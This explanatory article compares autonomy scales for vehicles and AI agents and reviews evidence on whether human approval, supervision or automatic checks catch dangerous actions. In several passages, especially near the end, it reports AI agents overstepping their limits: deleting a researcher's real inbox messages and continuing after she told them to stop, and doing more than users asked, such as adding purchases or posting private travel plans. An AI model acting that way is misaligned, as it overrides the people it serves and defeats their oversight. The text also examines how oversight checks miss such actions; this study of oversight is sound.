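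Researchers use these levels to describe the field and argue about regulation. The FDA sorts devices by risk, so a robot's level doesn't determine its legal category. The idea is still spreading. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) borrows from the driving and surgical scales to define three levels for AI agents that work with medical images, and acknowledges that no current system fully reaches the third.

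### The case against ladders

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended giving up on levels altogether. It had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and found them "counter-productive" because they directed attention to the computer and away from how it works with its operator. They also wrongly implied that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission.

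A drone might take off automatically, follow a route while someone watches, and wait for a person to decide what to photograph. Several of these functions can run at once, each with its own division of work between person and machine. The board wanted designers to state who does what in each phase of a mission and at each rank.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) take the criticism further in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, arguing that "autonomy" mixes up self-sufficiency and self-directedness. These roughly match the capability and permission that Zheng and colleagues separate for software agents. A single number can't show that a system has more of one than the other. NASA's early Mars rovers, for example, were more self-sufficient than self-directed, because a mistake would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers managed them closely.

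Bradshaw and colleagues also point out that people can't work safely with a machine that is capable and free to act on its own if it can't show what it is doing or when it will finish. None of the grades for trains, ships or surgical robots measures whether a machine can show these things.

Any grade also depends on how broadly someone defines the task. Johnson and colleagues cite the driverless cars in a 2007 race organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The cars were fully autonomous at completing the course, but not at fetching groceries. If the task is defined narrowly enough, almost any machine is fully autonomous, including a thermostat.

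### What are ladders still good for?

The critics are right that the levels offer little help with design. An engineer who knows only that a pump should be "level 7" knows almost nothing about what to build. But *Modeling Human–System Interaction* points out that the 1978 paper was never meant to guide design, so some of this criticism applies to how later readers used it.

Levels can still help researchers compare versions of one machine doing one job. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people ran the same simulated control task with different parts of it automated. When software chose between options, people had less work and a better grasp of the situation, though performance improved only slightly. When people and software drew up the options together, they did worse than either did alone, so an intermediate level of automation doesn't always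 combine the strengths of both.

Such results may not carry over to real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that models based on levels may not describe how operators of complex systems behave, and they want researchers to move away from artificial tasks. Regulators and official bodies still use levels anyway. The FAA, for example, includes a list of them in its design standard.

Autonomy ladders seem most useful when they cover one practical question about one job, as the train grades do, and when nobody treats the grade as a measure of danger. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes a way for companies to sort AI agents by risk. It scores autonomy and eleven other factors, such as whether anyone can undo the agent's actions and how sensitive its data are, but it automatically puts any agent at the top autonomy level in the highest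 risk tier. At that level, an agent that files public weather reports unattended would get the same rating as one that moves money.

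## How is autonomy graded in AI agents?

AI agents have no equivalent of J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen scales, and "level 3" means something different on nearly every one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes five levels, which Liu and colleagues, Safin and Balta, and the AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 products, all use or adapt.

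### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang name each level after the user's role. Their examples date from June 2025.

| Level | User's role | Who plans | Who acts | What control the user keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user | The user, with help on request | Starts or approves everything the agent does | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both | Both | Can edit the plan and take over at any time | OpenAI's Operator, which used a web browser |
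| L3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Mostly the agent | Can pause it and request changes, but perhaps not take over | Gemini Deep Research |
| L4 | Approver | The agent | The agent | Approves consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck | Devin, a coding agent |
| L5 | Observer | The agent | The agent | Can read a log and switch the agent off | Voyager, which plays Minecraft |

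Suppose a user wants a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. At L1, the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises articles when asked. At L2, the agent drafts a plan, which the user edits, and the user may do the data analysis themselves. At L3, the agent does most of the research but asks the user which topics to explore further.

At L4, the agent shows its plan without inviting comments and interrupts only when it needs something like a password or approval. An L3 agent might ask what the user wants from a report, whereas an L4 agent chooses a bulleted summary and asks the user to approve it. An L5 agent delivers a finished report, and the user can't redirect it along the way.

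The name "approver" is a little misleading, because an L1 agent also needs approval for any action it suggests. An agent that needs approval for every action can therefore be near the bottom of the scale, while one that needs it only for a few important steps is near the top.

The user can also be another AI system. If a chatbot sends a health question to a specialised medical agent, the chatbot is that agent's user. The medical agent could be at L1, acting only on the chatbot's commands, with no human supervising the exchange.

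### Can a designer choose any level?

Feng and colleagues use the same model, tools and computer for all five versions of the research agent to support their claim that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. The claim is convincing when a designer wants to restrict a capable agent, since ordinary software can block every payment until the user approves it. It is weaker at L3 and L4, where the agent often has to recognise when to involve the user, a capability some agents lack.

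*Agents of Chaos* (2026) places its agents at L2 on a scale by Mirsky (2025) that runs from L0 to L5. The agents sent e-mails, ran shell commands and managed files by themselves, but they didn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when they should defer to their owner. An L3 agent has to monitor its own limits and hand over to a person in time, so an agent that just gets stuck and waits doesn't qualify.

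Agents rank higher on Mirsky's scale if they ask at the right moment, while Feng's levels rise as the user does less. An agent that deletes the wrong files without asking could be at L4 or L5 on Feng's scale but only L2 on Mirsky's.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body should certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. This could be a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company. The process would work as follows:

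1. The developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher.
2. The certifying body runs its own private tests.
3. If the agent passes, the body issues a digital certificate that other developers and agents can read.
4. The developer renews the certificate when the agent's model, prompts, tools or surroundings change, with a quicker review for minor updates.

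A certificate of an agent's autonomy level could help developers combine agents from different companies. For example, a group of only L1 agents would get nothing done, because each would be waiting for instructions. The certificate could also help safety testers choose what to examine, such as long-term planning in an L5 agent or the timing of questions in an L3 agent.

However, a certificate wouldn't show that an agent was safe. Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that can earn money on its own with an L4 agent that needs one simple approval to do the same. The two are about equally risky if the user readily approves.

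Consumer products would also be awkward to certify. The certificate sets a maximum level of autonomy, so a chatbot with an "Allow all actions" setting would need a certificate that covers that setting, even if most customers never used it. Companies update their models and tools so often that the certifying body might spend most of its time on renewals.

### Grading the AI's role instead

*Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents an earlier scale that names each level for what the AI does. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) lists the levels as tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. They range from a person using the AI for small parts of a task they control to the AI working by itself.

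The two scales are easy to confuse because they share role names. The "consultant" is the AI at level 2 of Morris's scale, where the user is in charge, but the user at level 3 of Feng's, where the AI is in charge. "Collaborator" is level 3 on Morris's scale and level 2 on Feng's.

Morris and colleagues grade performance separately from autonomy, on a scale from "emerging" to "superhuman", but they link higher levels of autonomy to greater capability. Feng and colleagues object that capable models are useful at every level of autonomy. Both can be right, since running an agent safely at the highest level requires a capable model, which a designer can also use at the lowest level.

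### Borrowing the driving levels

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the six levels of driving automation to AI agents in general. The "principal" is the person, or sometimes another system, that directs the agent.

- **A.0:** the system acts only as the principal dictates.
- **A.1:** it can do one automated task, and the principal directly oversees the rest.
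- **A.2:** it can do a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and ready to take control.
- **A.3:** it does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input on critical decisions.
- **A.4:** it does all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them.
- **A.5:** it does everything without oversight.

They consider A.5 undesirable unless the agent's abilities and effects are tightly limited and its goals are reliably aligned with what people want.

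Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade three other properties from 0 to 5. Efficacy is how much an agent can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. Goal complexity is how well it can break a goal into parts and balance them. Generality is the range of tasks it can do.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
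| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's robotaxi | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy grade, but AlphaGo can only place stones on a board, while Claude can operate a computer. The grade doesn't reflect this difference, which is the main reason to supervise Claude more closely.

The efficacy scale has no category that fits many consumer agents. It sorts environments into simulated, physical, and "mediated" ones, where the AI affects the world only through people. An agent that makes a bank transfer isn't in a simulation, doesn't handle physical objects and may not need a person to pass on its request. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the efficacy scale a starting point and suggest that it could also consider speed, scale and reversibility.

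### Separating "can" from "may"

Zheng and colleagues, the ExxonMobil team that separates capability from permission, give each system two grades. The capability grade runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. The permission grade has five levels too:

- **A1, "hands on":** the agent does one limited task each time a person calls it.
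- **A2, "instructions on":** it gives advice, and people carry it out.
- **A3, "eyes on":** it carries out several steps under supervision. Each action needs approval unless someone can reverse it or limit the damage.
- **A4, "mind on":** it works towards a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step, even if some steps are irreversible.
- **A5, "mind off":** it makes decisions within policies that people set beforehand.

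Reviewers first grade the system's capability, which sets the highest permission it could have. They then assess the risk and choose a lower permission if it is unacceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

ExxonMobil applied this to a system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of C4 work but has only A3 permission, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of C3 work but is limited to giving advice, at A2, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

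The order of the lowest two levels is odd. An A1 agent may carry out a small task on command, such as switching off a lamp, while an A2 agent, such as a chatbot, may only advise. A2 is the higher grade and covers broader work, but it allows less direct action.

### One chatbot, two settings

ChatGPT's approval settings show how much the choice of scale matters. With "Always ask" selected, the user in the dentist example approves all seven tool calls, including the e-mail to the surgery, but with "Allow all actions" the user approves none. The grades below come from applying the published definitions to this example, which the researchers didn't grade themselves.

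| Scale | "Always ask" | "Allow all actions" |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L1 by its approvals, L4 by its planning | L4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.2 | A.4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | A3 | A4 |

The second setting doesn't get a lower grade on any of the scales. Zheng's capability grade is the same for both settings because the software hasn't changed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy grade is also the same because ChatGPT can reach the same calendar and e-mail account.

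The size of the difference depends on the scale. In Feng's levels, a user who approves every action also does the planning. Here ChatGPT plans all seven steps and the user only approves them, so no level fits well. On Zheng's scale, the difference comes from the e-mail, which nobody can unsend. If the user let ChatGPT move the calendar entry without asking but still had to approve the e-mail, the permission could stay at A3, because the user can move the entry back. Feng's scale has no exception for reversible actions.

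### How autonomous are real products?

Staufer and colleagues published the 2025 AI Agent Index in February 2026. They used language models to search for candidates and found 95, of which 30 qualified. To qualify, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls by itself, change things on a computer and work on many kinds of task. It also had to be available to the public, need no programming skills, and come from a major company or attract wide interest.

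Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and at least one other person checked each entry. They then gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four companies offered substantive comments.

The Index grades autonomy on Feng's levels. Feng is one of its authors, so this isn't independent support for the scale.

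| Type of agent | Products | Usual levels | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat apps with tools | 12 | L1–L3 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4–L5 | 60% |
| Business agents | 13 | L1–L2 while someone sets them up, often L3–L5 once running | 66% |

Business agents can have two very different autonomy grades, one for setup and one for operation, because a person sets them up once and an event starts them later. On HubSpot's Breeze, for example, a person fills in a template and decides which actions need approval. A change in a customer's record can later start the agent with nobody watching.

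Chat apps vary as well. The Index puts ordinary chat at L1 but "deep research" at L3 to L5, and gives ChatGPT's agent a range of L2 to L4. Such wide ranges avoid false precision but are not very informative. The ratings date from the end of 2025, before Anthropic made Auto mode the default in most Claude apps.

Approval rules differ by product type. Three coding agents require confirmation for sensitive steps such as editing files or running commands, while four browser agents require it only for high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Five products let users watch critical actions live.

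The researchers found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. For four others, including Breeze and IBM's watsonx, they found no documented way to stop an agent that runs by itself. Some business platforms only let a customer stop all their agents at once, even if just one has made a mistake.

The companies disclose less about safety. Only four products have a safety report that covers the agent itself and not just the model behind it. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 products and no information about outside testing for 23. A company may have run tests without publishing them, but customers can't tell whether it did.

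The Index also shows that converting one scale into another is hard. It required products to have at least "intermediate" autonomy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which it treated as L2 on Feng's. But an intermediate agent does most tasks independently and needs input only on critical decisions, which sounds closer to L3.

### Why agents don't fit the driving levels

The driving levels work because every driving feature does roughly the same job, and the maker of a motorway feature can describe its operational design domain, meaning the conditions it is designed to work in. A general-purpose agent might book a flight and then edit a tax return, using websites its maker has never seen. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level A.4 applies "in certain circumstances", but nobody can list those circumstances for such an agent.

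How much autonomy an agent should have can also change with its circumstances. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent tested in calm markets. In a crash, those tests no longer justify letting it trade alone, even though its model and passwords are unchanged. Shajari's proposed software would reduce the agent's trading limits, require approval or let it only make recommendations. It would also reject any order queued under the agent's earlier, wider authority. Shajari has tested the software only with simulated trades.

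Reversibility also matters more in grading agents than in grading driving automation. J3016's levels don't need to reflect how easily a driver could undo each lane change, but an agent can mix harmless and permanent actions within a minute, such as drafting an e-mail, deleting the draft and then sending another. Safin and Balta therefore use two scales, one for how the user and the agent share control and one for what the agent's tools let it do, including how reversible its actions are.

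The analogy with cars is weakest on fallback. A car in trouble can usually respond the same way each time, by stopping, although that is sometimes dangerous. An agent can also stop safely while it is still comparing flights, but if it stops after cancelling the old flight and before booking the new one, its user has no ticket. It may need to finish the new booking, restore the old one or call the user, depending on the airline's rules. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* requires an off-switch at L5 but does not specify what the agent should do after someone presses it.

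Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's version also loses the most useful distinction in the driving levels, which is whether the system or a person provides the fallback. A Level 4 car has to provide its own, but an A.4 agent can rely on its principal when circumstances change. In that respect A.4 is closer to Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over.

The analogy still works for narrow agents. If an agent only reschedules appointments at three named clinics, the company could specify that domain and a safe fallback, which is to keep the old appointment until the clinic confirms the new one. These details are more useful to a patient than a level number.

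### Can anyone measure a level?

Most of these grades come from a developer's description or a researcher's reading of it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried reading the code instead. Three people rated ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for making agents, without running them. They looked at which actions an agent can take, where it runs, how its parts interact, when it consults a person and what it records.

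An AutoGen agent's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Even with "always", a developer can let the agent continue after a delay if nobody replies. An agent that talks to the user may also direct other agents that never do. The raters put seven of the ten applications in the group that never consults the user.

The raters' overall agreement was 0.64, on a measure where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. It was only 0.30 for the actions an agent can take, partly because developers can add their own tools. Outsiders also need access to the code, but the AI Agent Index found that 23 of its 30 products were fully closed.

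Evaluators can also grade an agent by running it and logging how much help it needs. Feng and colleagues suggest setting a pass mark and first testing the agent alone. If it fails, a person answers its requests for approval in the next round, then gives advice in the round after that, and so on until it passes. If the pass mark is 90% and the agent scores 70% alone, 75% with approvals and 92% with advice, it would be at L3.

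This measures what happens in use, but it also makes the grade depend on capability again. If a better model raises the agent's unaided score to 95%, the agent moves from L3 to L5, even if the rules about when it must ask stay the same. Lassiter and Bent found that most tests of autonomy already rely on capability benchmarks, so it is common to confuse the two.

Counting approvals is simpler, and companies already have the data. Anthropic, for instance, has counted how often people interrupt Claude Code. But a count treats all approvals alike. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several tools. They conclude that the answer may depend on the actions involved.

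A better measure would be the share of irreversible actions that had approval. In the dentist example, "Always ask" produces seven approval requests and "Allow read actions" produces three, but both score 100% because both require approval for the irreversible e-mail, while "Allow all actions" scores zero.

*Soei* (2026) proposes five autonomy levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended. An agent would have to earn each level separately for each type of task, and the software would automatically move it to a lower level if a model update worsened its results in repeated tests or in real use.

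## Does human approval or supervision make these systems safer?

Approval and supervision both depend on a person noticing a mistake in time. Experiments with drivers and with users of AI agents suggest that people often don't, especially after a long uneventful period or dozens of routine requests. People do better when decisions are rare and they have the time and information to make them.

### The ironies of automation

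*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument about supervision. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate the work they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She argued that people do both jobs badly, and that automation makes them worse at taking over.

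It is hard to keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't do this effectively for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks.

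Taking over an automated plant is hard because skills fade without practice. The operator may also have little idea of what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Something has usually gone wrong when an operator has to take over, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

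Operators get less practice when a machine is more reliable, so the best automated systems may need the most spending on training. If a company installed a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen, and Bainbridge called such checking "an impossible task".

She still saw a place for human supervision, but her advice depended on how fast things go wrong. If a shutdown is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. A person can deal with a fault that leaves several minutes to work out what is happening. A failure within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the damage would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

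Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. It relied on published cases, so it couldn't establish how common the ironies were.

### How fast can drivers take over?

A driver using a Level 2 or Level 3 feature may have to take over at short notice. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants to study the time between an alert or hazard and the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

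A car at 110 km/h travels 83 metres in the 2.72 seconds people needed to take over. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds, or another 41 metres. People were about a second faster the second time they took over, but this offers little reassurance because a real driver's first emergency may come after months of uneventful trips.

The highest average, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. People generally took longer when they had more time, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. Under the UN rules, a Level 3 car must usually give the driver at least ten seconds before it starts to stop, which is far longer than the overall average. Zhang and colleagues cite one earlier review that also judged ten seconds adequate and another that considered anything under seven too short for a fully distracted driver.

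However, Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individuals could have taken much longer than these averages, and that collisions happen at the extremes. They add that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that faster takeovers were associated with harsher acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that a quick takeover is safe.

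Nearly all participants were in simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In most experiments, the drivers also received an alert. A Level 2 driver may have to notice the problem without one, so reaction times matter less than whether the driver is watching.

### Do Level 2 drivers keep watching?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied drivers' attention to the road while using partial automation over several weeks of ordinary driving. In the earlier of two studies, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, after a month of using Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

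A second study, published in 2024, followed 29 volunteers who drove with Pilot Assist. They were distracted 30% of the time, according to Malay Mail (2024). IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that they were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using the system than while driving unassisted. Some became more distracted as they got used to it, but others were distracted from the beginning.

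Reminders to pay attention were of limited help. Fourteen people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles, according to *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech*. The drivers responded within about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, and many soon learned when to expect the next reminder. Nudging the wheel has the same weakness as Bainbridge's log, because a driver can do it without looking up.

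These studies were small and measured attention, not crashes. Drivers may also wait for quiet stretches of road before looking away. But a Level 2 driver who is distracted 30% of the time will not always be looking when the system misses something.

### What went wrong in Tempe?

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was dark, but the street had lighting. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The car was on its second lap of a set route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, less than the half hour Bainbridge mentions.

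The car was travelling at 45 mph when its sensors detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept tracking her but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The employee was looking down at her phone. She looked up about one second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) names the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. At 45 mph, the car would cover about 113 metres in the 5.6 seconds between the sensors detecting the pedestrian and the impact. A driver who saw her as early as the sensors did and took the average 2.72 seconds to react would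 travel 55 metres before braking, then another 29 metres while braking hard at 7 metres per second squared, and would stop with almost 30 metres to spare.

The investigators described the employee's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which is closely related to the automation bias that affects people following a navigation app. They also faulted Uber for not doing enough to prevent this complacency or to check on its operators. The company had designed its system to leave emergency braking to the operator, and had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. So the car relied on a person for the fastest response it might need, the arrangement Bainbridge had warned against.

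After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and emergency braking available while its own system was driving. NTSB investigators criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that the woman had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

One crash can't show how often supervision fails, because there is no accident report when a test driver brakes in time. But the studies of Volvo and Tesla drivers suggest that the Tempe driver's failure was not a rare exception. An alert telling her to take over might not have saved the pedestrian, because a system can only issue an alert after it detects a problem.

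### Who catches more dangerous commands, people or software?

Approval seems easier than supervision because the software stops when the person should pay attention, but it may do this hundreds of times. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files, and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without prompts, often because there were so many to answer. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files. Some reports had both problems.

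Anthropic measured approval fatigue more directly in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command didn't run even if the tester approved it.

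The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The company then compared them with Auto mode's automatic check, a separate AI model that looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked 6 that the check allowed. If people blocked 143 commands in total, then people and the check both blocked 137, and neither blocked the remaining 110 of the 1,053.

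| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person approve whatever the check let through would have added almost nothing in this experiment. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If they had been as good at spotting these commands as the others, they would have caught about 16. The number is small, but it suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to recognise.

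Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed flat. Some of this decline may have a cause other than fatigue, since people who click quickly probably reach 50 prompts more often. Fatigue also explains only part of the problem, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even at the start.

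### How far can we trust the comparison?

Anthropic sells the product it tested and benefits if customers accept longer runs with fewer interruptions. Simon Willison (2026), an independent software developer, agreed that confirmation fatigue is real, but he noted that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test by Ji and colleagues, found that an earlier version of Claude Code's auto mode missed most actions that exceeded the user's request when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous (covered in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*). Anthropic's experiment used clearly dangerous commands, so its 89% figure doesn't apply when it's hard to tell what the user wanted.

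The setting was also artificial. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Nobody can tell from the experiment which effect was larger, though real stakes alone seem unlikely to raise 13.6% to 89%.

A high blocking rate also means little without the false-alarm rate, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The experiment doesn't provide a false-alarm rate, but according to Machine Heart, Anthropic had earlier reported that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests inside the company. If that rate holds elsewhere, the check's high score doesn't come from blocking everything.

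Anthropic's best reply to the objection that its evidence is artificial is a comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged them. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant at least the equivalent of deleting rows from a live database. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto mode. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every level of severity.

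This supports the experiment, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If, hypothetically, the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of Auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all Auto mode sessions, and Auto mode's advantage would disappear. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish how often each kind of session was flagged.

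The alternative to an automatic check is often no check at all. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run nearly any command without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off. A fair test should therefore also compare Auto mode with what people do once they tire of approving commands. The case for Auto mode's check looks stronger in that comparison.

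### Why do people reject plans more often than prompts?

Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of plans for a whole task. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people think harder about plans.

That is probably right, but the two percentages don't measure the same thing. Most single actions are harmless, so a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. A programmer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design. The 39% shows that many people read plans and disagree with them, but showing that they also catch more dangers would require another experiment, with dangerous steps hidden in the plans.

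Users can probably judge a plan more easily than a series of individual actions. A plan comes up once per task and describes a goal that the user can compare with what they wanted. Many approval prompts show only a raw command on a single line, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves the user more or less guessing.

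Approving a plan doesn't control everything an agent does afterward, however. Software professionals in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than asked without breaking any permission rule. The study also warns companies not to take repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, since people may approve out of habit or because they have a deadline.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

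People who stop approving each step may start supervising instead. In Anthropic's usage study of February 2026, experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer steps than new users but interrupted more often. Claude Code then asked for approval by default, so users who let it run without approval had changed the setting.

This pattern arises because someone who approves every step can redirect Claude at the next request and rarely needs to interrupt it. Users most often interrupted Claude to correct it or supply technical information it lacked (32% of interruptions), so many were following the work closely enough to see that it was going wrong.

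Some tasks are easier to supervise closely than others. Half of all turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch, but the longest took over 45 minutes. Among customers who built their own software on Claude, people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones.

Claude also stops to ask questions, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. This could reduce the burden on the supervisor, though Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

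The usage study doesn't measure whether any of this prevented harm. Inside the company, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that people can step in less often and still get better work, but it doesn't show whether the remaining interventions caught the dangerous mistakes.

Interrupting an agent also works only if it stops. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. She was supervising the agent and noticed the mistake, but messaging it wasn't a reliable way to stop it.

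### Do coding results apply to everyone else?

Automatic checks are spreading beyond programmers. They became the default in Claude Code on most individual and team plans in August 2026. A later version starts in Auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). When Anthropic announced in October that most Claude apps would follow, it noted that its published data came from Claude Code. Someone who uses Claude to arrange a holiday is therefore relying on a check tested mainly on programming.

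Yan's study is the closest evidence on ordinary consumers. In August 2026, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven were overreach, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, reading private messages or announcing online that the user was travelling.

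Participants used one of three systems. The first required the user to approve every action. In the second, a model approved some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third let users write standing rules for four categories, such as spending money or deleting things, and choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Ask about everything | Model filters first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
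| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that wrote its own rules blocked the least overreach, but the rules themselves didn't cause most of what went ahead. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. They explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group.

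People with their own rules may have approved more because they felt the rules already protected them, but the study can't show this. Some participants joined later and went into the rules group instead of being assigned at random, although the result was similar without them. The gap between the rules group and the model-filter group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

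The model filter referred all seven overreach actions to the user, but people approved 46% of them. An automatic check that refers uncertain actions to a person can stop them only if that person rejects them. Claude's Auto mode instead blocks a risky action and looks for another route, returning to manual approval only after repeated blocks.

These consumers still blocked a far larger share of unwanted actions than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. They had at most 18 requests to read, written in plain language, and they seem to have judged each one rather than approving by reflex. When the assistant asked about everything, 88% of people let it call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly about the trip.

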